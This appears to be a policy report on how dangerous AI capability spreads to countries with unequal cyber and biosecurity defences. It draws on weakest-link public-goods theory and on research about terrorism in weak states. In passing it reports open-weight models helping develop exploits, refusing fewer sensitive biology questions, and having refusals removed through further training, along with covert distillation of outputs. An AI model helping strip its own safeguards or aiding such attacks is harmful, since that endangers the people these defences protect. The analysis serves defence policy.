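# Unequal national defences and global catastrophe as dangerous AI capability spreads

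## How dangerous AI capability spreads among countries with unequal defences

AI proliferation is the spread of a dangerous AI capability from the few developers who first build it to many users, through falling costs, published models, copying or theft. Most of the concern is about AI that helps people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies also show hostile groups, some linked to states, using AI tools in cyber operations.

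Countries differ greatly in how well they could handle more cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. A few can identify a new virus within days and have specialists on call when hackers shut down a hospital. Many have little capacity for either. Some people conclude that the world is only as safe as its least defended country, since an attack or outbreak that starts there will reach everyone else. Others doubt that global catastrophes start in such places, or think that rich countries could keep most of the damage out.

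### Why the first developers cannot keep a capability to themselves

The most capable AI models at any given time, called frontier models, come from a handful of companies because training one takes enormous computing power and rare expertise. That barrier weakens as chips improve, researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, and knowledge of what works spreads.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the US research institute RAND, models how this affects governments that want to keep a dangerous capability away from people they do not trust. In the model, each actor acquires the capability if it is worth more to them than it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors acquire it.

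Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that reproducing a capability costs $500 million in the year it appears, and that five governments want it enough to pay. A few years later it costs $5 million, and three hundred actors find it worth paying for, though none of them wants it more than before. Governments limit access through a control regime of export controls, cloud access rules and inspections, which allows twenty of these actors to have the capability. At the start, the regime had nobody to stop. Now it has to stop 280, and if it can effectively monitor only a hundred, it has failed. One of Sytsma's main points is that controls can weaken like this without any change in policy.

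Failure requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence most of them. Export controls and cloud access rules work by raising the cost of acquisition, so they deter actors who were only just willing to pay. In the invented example, doubling the cost from $5 million to $10 million deters a gang that would have paid $7 million but has little effect on a government that would have paid $500 million. Sytsma concludes that such tools provide a limited period of extra time and may never contain the capability permanently.

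Governments can lengthen the window by finding enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Sytsma advises using the time to build safeguards further downstream, around the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, since those may stay scarce after the models have become common. This seems to suit biology better than hacking. Someone who learns from a model how to grow a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can watch for, while an attacker with working code from a model needs only a computer and a target.

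Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is more sceptical of controls, arguing that a seriously enforced nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Toner prefers to build up society's resilience during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Toner and RAND largely agree on the basic economics, and both expect the capability to spread. But how much anyone can do during the buffer depends on whether it lasts months or years, and RAND's framework is stylised and gives no dates.

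### How far the freely available models lag behind

The progress of open-weight models is the best available measure of how quickly dangerous AI capability spreads. Their trained parameters (the "weights") are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request or ban a customer. The developer has no such control over a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

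*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

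Those figures are for general capability, and the lag looks somewhat longer for cyber skills. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model on the research organisation Epoch AI's cyber scale in October 2026. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on general capability early in 2026.

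Government testers get similar results. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. It therefore lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models in AISI's tests. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with the February model's.

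The estimated gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have had models this good for some time before releasing them, which would make the full interval longer. The evidence on cyber capability suggests a lag of about half a year, give or take a few months. None of these tests measures the lag in models' ability to help with biological weapons.

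The largest models need expensive servers, so publishing their weights does not immediately make their capabilities available to everyone. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Renting computing power is already cheap for some purposes. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

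Safeguards on such models provide limited protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did. People can also try to remove the remaining refusals through further training.

Capability also spreads from closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. According to a disclosure cited by Just Security, a US law and policy journal, employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code to collect the outputs of American models and hid the traffic behind third-party routers. Controls can even increase demand for open models. Lawfare reports that after the US Commerce Department decided to ban Anthropic's Fable 5, a decision it later reversed, the defence contractor Palantir urged customers worldwide to turn to open-weight models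 so that they could "control their fate".

But AI can be available in a country without being widely used. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, whereas Bengio and colleagues think the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use makes defence harder, because a country that wants AI to help guard its hospitals and power stations has to get it into thousands of organisations, while an attacker needs only one copy of a model, from anywhere.

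### What it takes to be well defended

Defensive capacity is a country's ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from an attack or outbreak. In cybersecurity, it includes promptly updated software, trained staff and a national team that responds to incidents. In health, it means laboratories and reporting systems that can detect an unusual cluster of illness, and hospitals, stockpiles and plans to deal with it. The rest is regulation, which means rules on who may buy dangerous materials, what security a power company must have and what an AI developer must test, along with a state able to enforce them.

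Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, set out a way to assess all this for AI risks in particular. They borrow from research on disasters, where analysts break a loose idea such as resilience into parts and then pick measurable indicators to stand in for each part. Vulnerability, in their scheme, covers the background conditions that make a society easy to hurt. Coping capacity is what it can call on in the immediate aftermath of a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the policies that lower the risk over the medium and long term, and most regulation belongs there. These are some of the indicators they propose:

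| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health; hospital capacity; presence of extremist groups; availability of weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install patches | Emergency plans; disease surveillance; medical stockpiles; trained responders |
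| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term preparedness planning |

In the top row, reliance on digital services counts as a vulnerability, so a rich, highly connected country can be more exposed to a cyberattack than a poor one, however good its response teams are. Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, where 97.1% of people use the internet. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of just under 20% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

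The trial found that Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per thousand people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and that in 2024 only 15% of its government bodies met the cybersecurity practices required of them. Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether this was good enough for a world of widely available AI, because they had neither defined an adequate level of resilience nor gathered comparable data from other countries. They did not attempt an overall score, and concluded only that Australia might do well to improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, its government cybersecurity and its cyber workforce.

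Nobody has yet shown which of these indicators predict harm from AI. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection indicative and ask for evidence on how such harms come about. They also suggest that developers could adjust safeguards by country, with stricter refusals where cyber resilience is low. A company could do this for a model it runs itself, but once the weights are public, the same model is available in the best and worst defended countries at the same time.

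### How wide the measured gap is

Two established indexes allow comparisons between countries, and both are older than the current worry about AI. The Global Health Security Index, or GHS Index, uses public data to give each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for epidemic preparedness. It covers prevention, detection, response, the health system, commitments and financing, and the country's underlying risks, according to Devex's *World ‘dangerously unprepared’ for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds*. The first edition came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19. The 2021 edition drew on lessons from the pandemic and on wider data, including data on supply chains and public trust, according to the GHS Index's *Methodology*.

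That 2021 edition is still the latest to cover the whole world. The United States came first with 75.9 and Australia second with 71.1, while Yemen scored 16.1 and Somalia came last with 16.0. The average was 38.9, closer to the bottom than to the top. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Global Health Security (GHS) Index 2021* (2021) reprints a release in which the index's publishers judged countries at every income level to be "dangerously unprepared". African countries have newer scores from 2026, but these come from a separate index that uses an updated version of the framework and data checked with local partners, so comparing them directly with the 2021 figures would be unwise.

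These scores measure capacity on paper, and Cheng, Wang and colleagues found that such assessments did not consistently match how countries performed in the pandemic. Australia ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, with a score of 82.2. It also ranked second for dual-use research (work that could serve a weapon as well as a cure) and the culture of responsible science, but with a score of only 50. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA before selling it. Almost every country was therefore weak in this area of regulation, and the gap between the best and worst protected countries was smaller than the overall scores suggest.

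For cybersecurity, the usual source is the *Global Cybersecurity Index*, which ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compiles from government submissions that it verifies. The index covers legal, technical and organisational measures, skills development, and cooperation. The 2024 edition sorts countries into five tiers and places 46 in the top tier, labelled "role modelling". ITU began work on the next edition only in April 2026, when it sent out its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

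The index measures commitment, which can differ greatly from practice. Australia is in the top tier, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required standard. A low tier probably does indicate weak defences, since a country with no response team or cybercrime law is unlikely to be well defended, but a high tier is much weaker evidence of safety. Gandhi and colleagues looked for a more detailed measure but found no cybersecurity index with useful data on individual indicators.

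### Three claims that are easy to run together

The conclusion that the weakest countries endanger everyone, which scores of 76 and 16 might suggest, combines several claims that could each be true or false separately.

The local exposure claim is that weakly defended countries will suffer most from widely available AI capability. For example, the same malicious software might lock hospital computers in two countries. Technicians in one country restore the records from backups by the next morning, but hospitals in the other have no backups, and patients go without treatment for weeks. This harm is serious and a good reason to help the second country, but it does not necessarily endanger anyone elsewhere.

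The entry claim is that a catastrophe is most likely to begin in a weakly defended country. A group that wants to make a pathogen might, for instance, set up where nobody checks orders for synthetic DNA and the police have lost control of the territory. Low scores alone cannot establish this claim, because such a group also needs skilled people, equipment and reliable electricity, which are easier to find in richer countries. Richer countries can also have the gaps it would look for. Australia, for example, has no rule requiring synthetic DNA orders to be screened.

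The spread claim is that harm that begins in one country will reach well-defended ones. For disease, this is close to the official view of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one of the GHS Index's two publishers. NTI's *Global Health Security Index* states that biological threats "in any country" can pose risks to global health, security and the economy.

The world is only as safe as its least defended country if a catastrophe can both begin there and spread to other countries. The danger that a weak country poses to a strong one is roughly the chance that a catastrophe begins in the weak country multiplied by the chance that it then crosses the border on a large scale, so the danger is tiny if either chance is. Harm can also spread from a well-defended country. In July 2024 a faulty software update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, disrupted computers around the world and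 cost Australia more than a billion Australian dollars. No attacker was involved. The disruption began in the United States, which has the highest GHS score, and did some of its damage in Australia, which has the second highest.

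## The case that the world is only as safe as its least defended country

A weakest-link good is a shared benefit whose level depends entirely on whoever contributes least. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, illustrated the idea with a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so someone behind a three-metre dyke is no safer than a neighbour behind a one-metre dyke.

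Some people argue that AI is making the world only as safe as its least defended country. As models spread, the same dangerous capability reaches every country at about the same time. Rich countries can keep strengthening their own defences, but on this view much of that effort is wasted while other countries' defences stay weak.

### How contributions combine

A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group shares, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that people's contributions to such a good simply add up, but Hirshleifer pointed out that they can combine in other ways. If x₁ is the first country's contribution, x₂ the second's and so on, and X is the protection that everyone ends up with, the main possibilities are:

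- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every unit counts the same, whoever provides it. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work like this.
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution.
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), the largest contribution. Once one country has discovered a vaccine, it no longer matters that the others failed to.

Many real cases fall between summation and the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for them in a correction to the original article. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. This is ordinary summation if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. If larger contributions have smaller weights but still count, economists call the result a weaker-link good.

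The economist Richard Cornes extended the theory to such cases in 1993. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a smoother formula: X = (b₁x₁^ρ + … + bₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ). The b's are fixed weights, and ρ determines how well a large contribution makes up for a small one. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the weakest-link rule. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, treats efforts to keep out foreign plants and animals as a weaker-link good, in which contributions above the lowest still help, but by less and less.

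Where help does the most good depends heavily on the choice of rule. The table shows what happens if three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ in the weaker-link case.

| How contributions combine | Shared protection | Gain if the weakest country adds one unit | Gain if the strongest country adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker-link | 6.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
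| Weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Taken literally, the claim about the least defended country belongs in the weakest-link row, where an extra unit of defence from the strongest country helps nobody. That is hard to believe about health or computer security. Good hospitals save patients at home whatever happens abroad, and a laboratory that identifies a new virus early helps everyone. The weaker-link version is much more plausible and still supports the main practical advice, which is to strengthen defences where they are weakest.

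Encouragingly, Hirshleifer also found that groups underprovide weakest-link goods less badly than summed goods, and best-shot goods worst of all. People can cut their own contribution to a summed good and rely on everyone else's, but a landowner on the island who skimps on the dyke gets flooded too.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks reproduces a textbook weakest-link game with two players. Contributing costs 1, and each player receives 2 if both contribute, for a net gain of 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Neither can gain by holding back while the other contributes, so each needs only to be confident that the other will contribute.

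### When countries need only to coordinate

Games like this have more than one Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Cornes and Hartley show that a weakest-link game is in equilibrium whenever all players contribute the same amount, from zero up to the amount the least ambitious player would choose alone. Everyone prefers the top of that range. If the players are all alike, the top is also the best outcome for the group, and they only have to coordinate on it.

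Getting everyone to make a high effort is hard even in a laboratory. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes a standard experiment in which eight players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player who chooses 7 earns 130 if everyone else does the same, but only 10 if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70. As the players repeat the game, the average choice falls below 2 and the lowest choice quickly gets close to 1.

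They are probably just being careful. A player who chooses 2 earns 80 if none of the other seven chooses 1, and 60 otherwise, so choosing 2 is worthwhile only if the chance that all seven stay above 1 is better than even. If each of them has a 10% chance of choosing 1, perhaps by mistake, the chance that none does is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and choosing 1 is the better option. In a game with the same payoffs and 195 countries, choosing 2 would be worthwhile only if each country's chance of making that mistake were below 0.4%.

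Treaties help somewhat. Caparrós and Finus report that when players could form a team whose members all had to follow the lowest number any of them proposed, the minimum typically ended up between 4 and 7. Team members did not risk paying for effort that the others failed to match.

Agreement alone is not enough when countries differ. A government with little money and more urgent problems will want to spend less on defence against epidemics than a rich one, and because the lowest contribution determines how well everyone is protected, it can hold all the others to its own level. Caparrós and Finus conclude that rich countries then have to pay poorer ones to do more. In their model, large inequalities make such a deal more stable. A few rich countries that want a lot of protection can afford to compensate many poor ones, and a rich country has a good reason to stay if its departure would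 make the whole agreement collapse.

### Why the last country may refuse

The best-developed example of a weakest-link problem between countries is the eradication of disease. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, combines a simple model of infection with game theory. It starts from the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a vaccine works perfectly and a fraction p of the population has had it, each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new cases. The disease dies out once that number falls below one, so a country has to vaccinate at least this share of its people:

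p_c = 1 − 1/R₀

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, which gives a threshold of 83%. Measles can have an R₀ more than twice as high, which raises the threshold above 90%.

A country whose vaccination rate reaches the threshold p_c eliminates the disease within its borders. Eradication means eliminating it everywhere, so it depends on the country with the lowest rate. If p₁ to p_N are the rates in the N countries where the disease circulates, eradication requires min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ p_c. Until then, any country that has eliminated the disease can get it back. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox and then had it reintroduced from South Africa.

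Other countries' success in eliminating the disease both strengthens and weakens a government's incentive to do the same. If all the others have eliminated it, the last country can eradicate it and never pay for vaccination again. But fewer infections then arrive from abroad, so people in the last country are safer even if their government does nothing.

Suppose that eliminating the disease would cost the last country $100 million. If elimination would save that country $120 million in future vaccination and treatment, its government only needs to know that every other country will eliminate the disease too. This is a coordination problem, and a credible plan may solve it. If elimination would save the country only $60 million, its government will refuse, even when every other country has finished and the rest of the world would gain $900 million. Someone would then have to pay the country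 at least $40 million or threaten it with a loss of that size. Barrett's main result is that a country can have this incentive to refuse even when eradication is clearly worthwhile for the world, and that international institutions have little power to enforce anything.

Costs like these are realistic for some diseases. Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi (2015), in *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, reviewed 43 economic studies. One study of malaria in eight countries put the probability that elimination would save money compared with routine control at between 0% and 42%. Another found that controlling lymphatic filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, was more cost-effective over ten years than eliminating it, because curing the last few people is so expensive. Elimination may still be worthwhile for people's health, but a poor country's finance ministry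 could reasonably have other priorities.

Even smallpox eradication nearly failed for lack of support. Barrett puts its benefits at about ninety times its costs. Yet the World Health Organization approved the first budget by only two votes, and for seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons from smallpox for malaria, describes the fear of "ping-pong smallpox", in which countries would keep reinfecting one another. A conference in 1960 urged countries to vaccinate at the same time. Brazil and many African countries declined to start programmes, and only dedicated funding, which began in 1967, persuaded countries to expand their efforts.

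In Barrett's model, countries coordinate on eradication in large part because success would mean never having to vaccinate again. Defence against hackers or engineered pathogens has no such end point. A poor country that sets up a cyber response team has to pay for it every year, and much of the benefit may go to foreigners. If AI does create a weakest-link problem, it is probably the kind that needs money or enforcement to solve.

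### One failure among many

People often express the same worry by saying that it takes only one country to fail. This is a different model from the lowest dyke. On the island, only the lowest dyke matters, and nobody needs to know the height of the second lowest. If any country could fail, all of their chances of failing matter. Call the chance that a catastrophe starts in country i in a given year pᵢ. The chance that one starts in at least one country is then 1 minus the product of each country's chance of not failing:

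P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose twenty weakly defended countries each have a 3% chance of failing in a given year, and 175 others each have a 0.1% chance. These numbers are invented and much too high to be a forecast. The chance that none of the weak countries fails is 0.97²⁰, or 54.4%, and the chance that none of the others fails is 0.999¹⁷⁵, or 83.9%. Multiplying them gives a 45.6% chance of a year with no failure, so the chance of at least one is about 54%.

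Halving the risk in the twenty weak countries lowers the total from 54% to 38%, while halving it in all 175 others lowers it only to 50%. Halving one weak country's risk lowers the total about thirty times as much as halving one strong country's. With figures like these, a rich country that cared only about its own safety might do better to spend its next dollar abroad.

But unlike on the island, the well-defended countries still affect the total risk. If the twenty weak countries became perfectly safe, the others would still produce a 16% chance of catastrophe every year, because there are so many of them. And if their risk were 0.35% each instead of 0.1%, halving it would do as much good as halving the risk in the weak countries, although each weak country would still be more than eight times as dangerous. So the argument holds only if the weakest countries account for most of the total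 risk, as well as being individually the most likely to fail.

The formula assumes that a failure in one country doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. AI could easily break that assumption, because a newly released model or a flaw in popular software might expose all the weak countries at once. In the extreme case, all twenty fail together in three years out of a hundred and none of them fails in the other ninety-seven. Each weak country's risk is still 3%, but the chance of at least one failure anywhere drops from 54% to about 19%, while the bad years become much worse.

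The assumption also fails when attackers can choose where to operate. If nineteen of the twenty weak countries improve their defences, a determined group may move to the twentieth, and the total risk hardly falls. The comparison with the lowest dyke fits this case well. Multiplying the chances makes more sense for accidents, since nobody chooses where those happen.

The formula also assumes that any single failure causes a global catastrophe. If only one failure in ten spread across the world and the rest stayed local, the annual chance of a global catastrophe in the example would be about 7.5% instead of 54%, though people in the countries that failed would be harmed just as much.

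### From dykes to AI

The AI version of the argument builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Like Sytsma, Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI models to weaken as costs fall. Training OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Even if some countries make safeguards compulsory, others probably won't.

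Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, which means reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Adaptation can take three forms, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy. To avoid a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, countries could agree to track down and prosecute attackers, which might deter them from trying. To defend against one, grid operators could use AI to find and fix weaknesses first, so that an attack is less likely to work. To remedy the damage, hospitals could install backup power and cities could practise restarting the grid, so that a successful attack kills fewer people.

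Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work while the technology changes quickly. That takes organisations with money and expertise, and institutions that can get people to act together. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that companies release models in stages to give society more time to prepare.

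Countries differ in how well they can adapt to a powerful AI model, so a company that releases one because it thinks society can adapt may be right about some countries and wrong about others. Restarting a power grid takes electrical engineers, and containing an outbreak takes clinics, sanitation and supplies that keep arriving during a quarantine. A government that needs urgent help from an AI company needs contacts there. Some defences may be easy to copy or buy, but trusted institutions and a trained workforce take a long time to build, and most developing countries may well still lack them in 2030. On this argument, better resilience in the United States or Britain cannot justify a careless release, because the same model will also reach countries that had no chance to prepare.

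This argument works even if the harm never reaches a rich country. For example, a region might try to set up its first digital banks, but its enemies use AI to rob them so often that people go back to cash, and a foreign company eventually sells the region a secure system that nobody there can maintain. Or a newly elected government after a civil war might face a flood of AI-generated lies in dozens of local languages, have no contacts at the technology companies that could remove them, and resort to force. Both would be disasters for the people involved, and both support the local exposure claim, that weakly defended countries will suffer most, but neither does much to show that everyone else is at risk.

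The argument is also stronger for some countries than for others. India can probably adapt to many of the changes AI brings, while the Democratic Republic of Congo will find it much harder. The poorest countries would be helpless against an attack from abroad, but very few people there may have the technical skills to misuse a powerful model. If so, the most exposed countries may be among the least likely places for a catastrophe to begin.

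*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes the fullest case that poorer countries have the most to fear. It describes six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, the erosion of local cultures, and AI that its developers fail to align with human values. In all but the last, AI makes an existing weakness worse. For example, many of these countries have no data protection law or struggle to enforce the one they have, and their courts are often too corrupt to stop a government from using AI to spy on its opponents.

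Abungu and colleagues come closest to the claim about global safety when they discuss war. Africa alone had more than fifty conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, so many groups might want better weapons. Sceptics reply that such groups lack the knowledge and computing power to use advanced AI. Abungu and colleagues answer that prices will fall, and that the groups could get the technology from smugglers, by adapting commercial products, or from foreign backers, as the factions in Sudan reportedly get drones. They also think that future AI could guide people without expertise through making a biological weapon, which a government or a rebel group might then use.

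A contagious weapon used in a civil war in a weakly defended country could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but Abungu and colleagues focus mainly on the danger to people in the countries at war. Misaligned AI could threaten everyone, but the threat would presumably start at the companies that build the most capable models, which are mostly in richer countries.

### What the argument needs

The local exposure claim needs little more than unequal defences and a capability that spreads widely. The claim that the least defended country limits everyone's safety needs a good deal more:

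1. **Dangerous capability arrives before adequate defences do.** The lag between closed and open-weight models is about half a year for cyber skills, and few countries can train a workforce or rebuild a health system in that time. For biology the timing is less clear.

2. **Catastrophes are likeliest to begin in weakly defended countries.** This is the entry claim. Poor surveillance and weak policing have to help attackers more than the shortage of skills and equipment hinders them. If the argument is to justify putting weak countries first, they also have to contribute a large share of the total risk, as they do in the invented example.

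3. **The harm spreads across borders on a large scale.** This is the spread claim. It is easiest to believe about a contagious disease that a weak health system is slow to notice. It is less obvious for a cyberattack, which may depend on software that only some countries use.

4. **Well-defended countries cannot shield themselves.** Brooks points out that Hirshleifer's island has a flaw here, because a worried landowner could build a dyke around the whole of their own property. In Brooks's version, two people each own half of a square island. Walling off one half means building along three sides instead of two, which costs half as much again but works whatever the neighbour does. The question for countries is whether closed borders, vaccines or separate computer networks could serve as that extra wall, and at what price.

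5. **Strict rules elsewhere cannot make up for weak rules in one country.** This matters most for regulation. If a company can publish a model from the most permissive country, or a criminal can order synthetic DNA through it, other governments' controls may achieve little. If the important companies and suppliers are all in a few countries, those countries' rules may be enough.

6. **Outside help can make a difference, but perhaps not soon enough.** People use the argument to support two different policies. Spending money on poor countries' defences makes sense only if the money actually improves them. Holding back a model for those countries' sake makes most sense if help would otherwise arrive too late, and it achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model a few months later.

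## The case that global threats rarely begin in the weakest states

In 2004 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said that the world's defences against terrorism and disease were "only as strong as their weakest link". Many American officials agreed. Al-Qaeda had organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 from Afghanistan, one of the world's poorest countries, and President George W. Bush concluded that failing states had become a bigger threat to the United States than conquering ones.

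The American political scientist Stewart Patrick has criticised this idea for years. In *Weak States and Global Threats*, Patrick (2006) objected that governments were basing policy on a few vivid examples and had hardly studied which weak states produced which dangers. In the World Bank's governance rankings, 44 countries and territories made up the bottom fifth, with Somalia last. That group did not include Saudi Arabia, where most of the September 11 hijackers came from; Colombia, the largest producer of cocaine; or China, where the respiratory disease SARS originated.

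Patrick accepts the local exposure claim, that people in weak states suffer most, but disputes the entry claim, that global threats are most likely to begin there.

### Why collapsed states make poor bases

Al-Qaeda struggled to operate in Somalia in the early 1990s, after the state had collapsed. *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats* (Patrick, 2017) describes intercepted messages in which its operatives repeatedly complained that it was hard to raise money, communicate, travel and stay safe. They had little local support, and the absence of a sovereign government made it easier for the United States to attack them.

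Patrick thinks terrorists with international aims do better in countries like Pakistan or Kenya, where officials may be corrupt but the banks, phones and airports work. The government's attitude also matters. The Taliban welcomed al-Qaeda to Afghanistan, and parts of the Pakistani government have tolerated several extremist groups. Other terrorists need no foreign base. Citizens and permanent residents of the European Union carried out the massacre at the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in 2015.

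Smugglers and fraudsters have similar needs, since they have to reach customers and launder their profits. In 2006 Patrick noted that organised crime had flocked to South Africa and Nigeria but not to Togo. His 2011 book *Weak Links*, excerpted by the Council on Foreign Relations, ranks 141 developing countries by how well their governments function and compares the ranking with several kinds of crime. The weakest states are prominent in piracy and some kinds of drug production, but they have no obvious connection with money laundering or human trafficking and play only a marginal part in cybercrime. The data are poor, though, and many of the figures come from governments, which may have reasons to understate or exaggerate the problem.

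The spread of nuclear technology may be a closer parallel to biological weapons, because it takes both technical skill and lax supervision. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan spent more than two decades selling nuclear know-how and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Corruption in Pakistan made this possible, but his network also needed countries with suitable factories and poorly enforced export controls, which it found in Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey.

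*Fixing Failed States*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further than Patrick. Logan and Preble say that a glance at any list of failed states shows no correlation between failure and danger to faraway countries. Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, regularly rank among the most failed. But glancing at a list is a weak test. Patrick argues more carefully and gives good reasons to worry less about collapsed states, but many of the corrupt but functioning states that cause more concern are also badly defended. Pakistan and Nigeria were both in the bottom fifth of the 2006 rankings.

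### What the terrorism statistics show

Two of the statistical studies that Patrick cites only partly support this case. *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?* (Coggins, 2015) examined 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not especially prone to terrorism. The exceptions were countries at war or in political collapse, which were significantly more likely to both suffer and produce terrorism. This counts against the idea that chaos deters terrorists.

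Part of the explanation may be that researchers often count insurgents' attacks as terrorism. According to Patrick, about 80% of the Americans officially listed as killed by terrorists between the September 11 attacks and 2015 died during combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those deaths are weak evidence about whether a war in one country endangers people in another.

George (2018), in *State Failure and Transnational Terrorism*, addresses this problem by examining where the attackers came from. Researchers call an attack transnational if it involves people or interests from more than one country, so a man who kidnaps a foreign aid worker in his own town counts. Using data from 1995 to 2013, George found that failed states had significantly more transnational attacks by their own nationals. But failed states neither produced terrorists who crossed borders to attack other countries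 nor attracted foreign terrorists. This is the best statistical evidence for Patrick's view. George also found that attacks in failed states were more logistically complex, apparently because nobody was effectively trying to stop them. A group that can survive in such a place may therefore be able to attempt something more ambitious.

An earlier study, *Incubators of Terror* (Piazza, 2008), reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data on 197 countries from 1973 to 2003. It found that chronically failing states were more likely to host groups that committed transnational attacks, to have nationals who committed them, and to be targets themselves. The different periods may explain some of the disagreement, but the definition of a transnational attack may explain more, since a country can produce many such attacks without any of its terrorists going abroad.

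Comparing countries by income gives a pattern closer to Patrick's. Enders, Hoover and Sandler (2014), in *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism*, ranked countries by income and calculated the share of attacks between 1970 and 2010 at each level. Attacks were concentrated in middle-income countries. The proposed explanation is that groups in very poor countries can't afford a sustained campaign, while rich governments can suppress the groups they face. But the concentration shifted towards poorer countries after the early 1990s, when religious fundamentalists and separatists became more important than left-wing groups, so the income level at which attacks are most common can evidently change within a couple of decades.

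*Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?* (2024) reports that terrorist groups become more likely to end as their host state controls more of its territory, up to a threshold. Weak states may therefore be poor bases for attacking another continent but still suit groups trying to survive.

### Whether attackers move to softer targets

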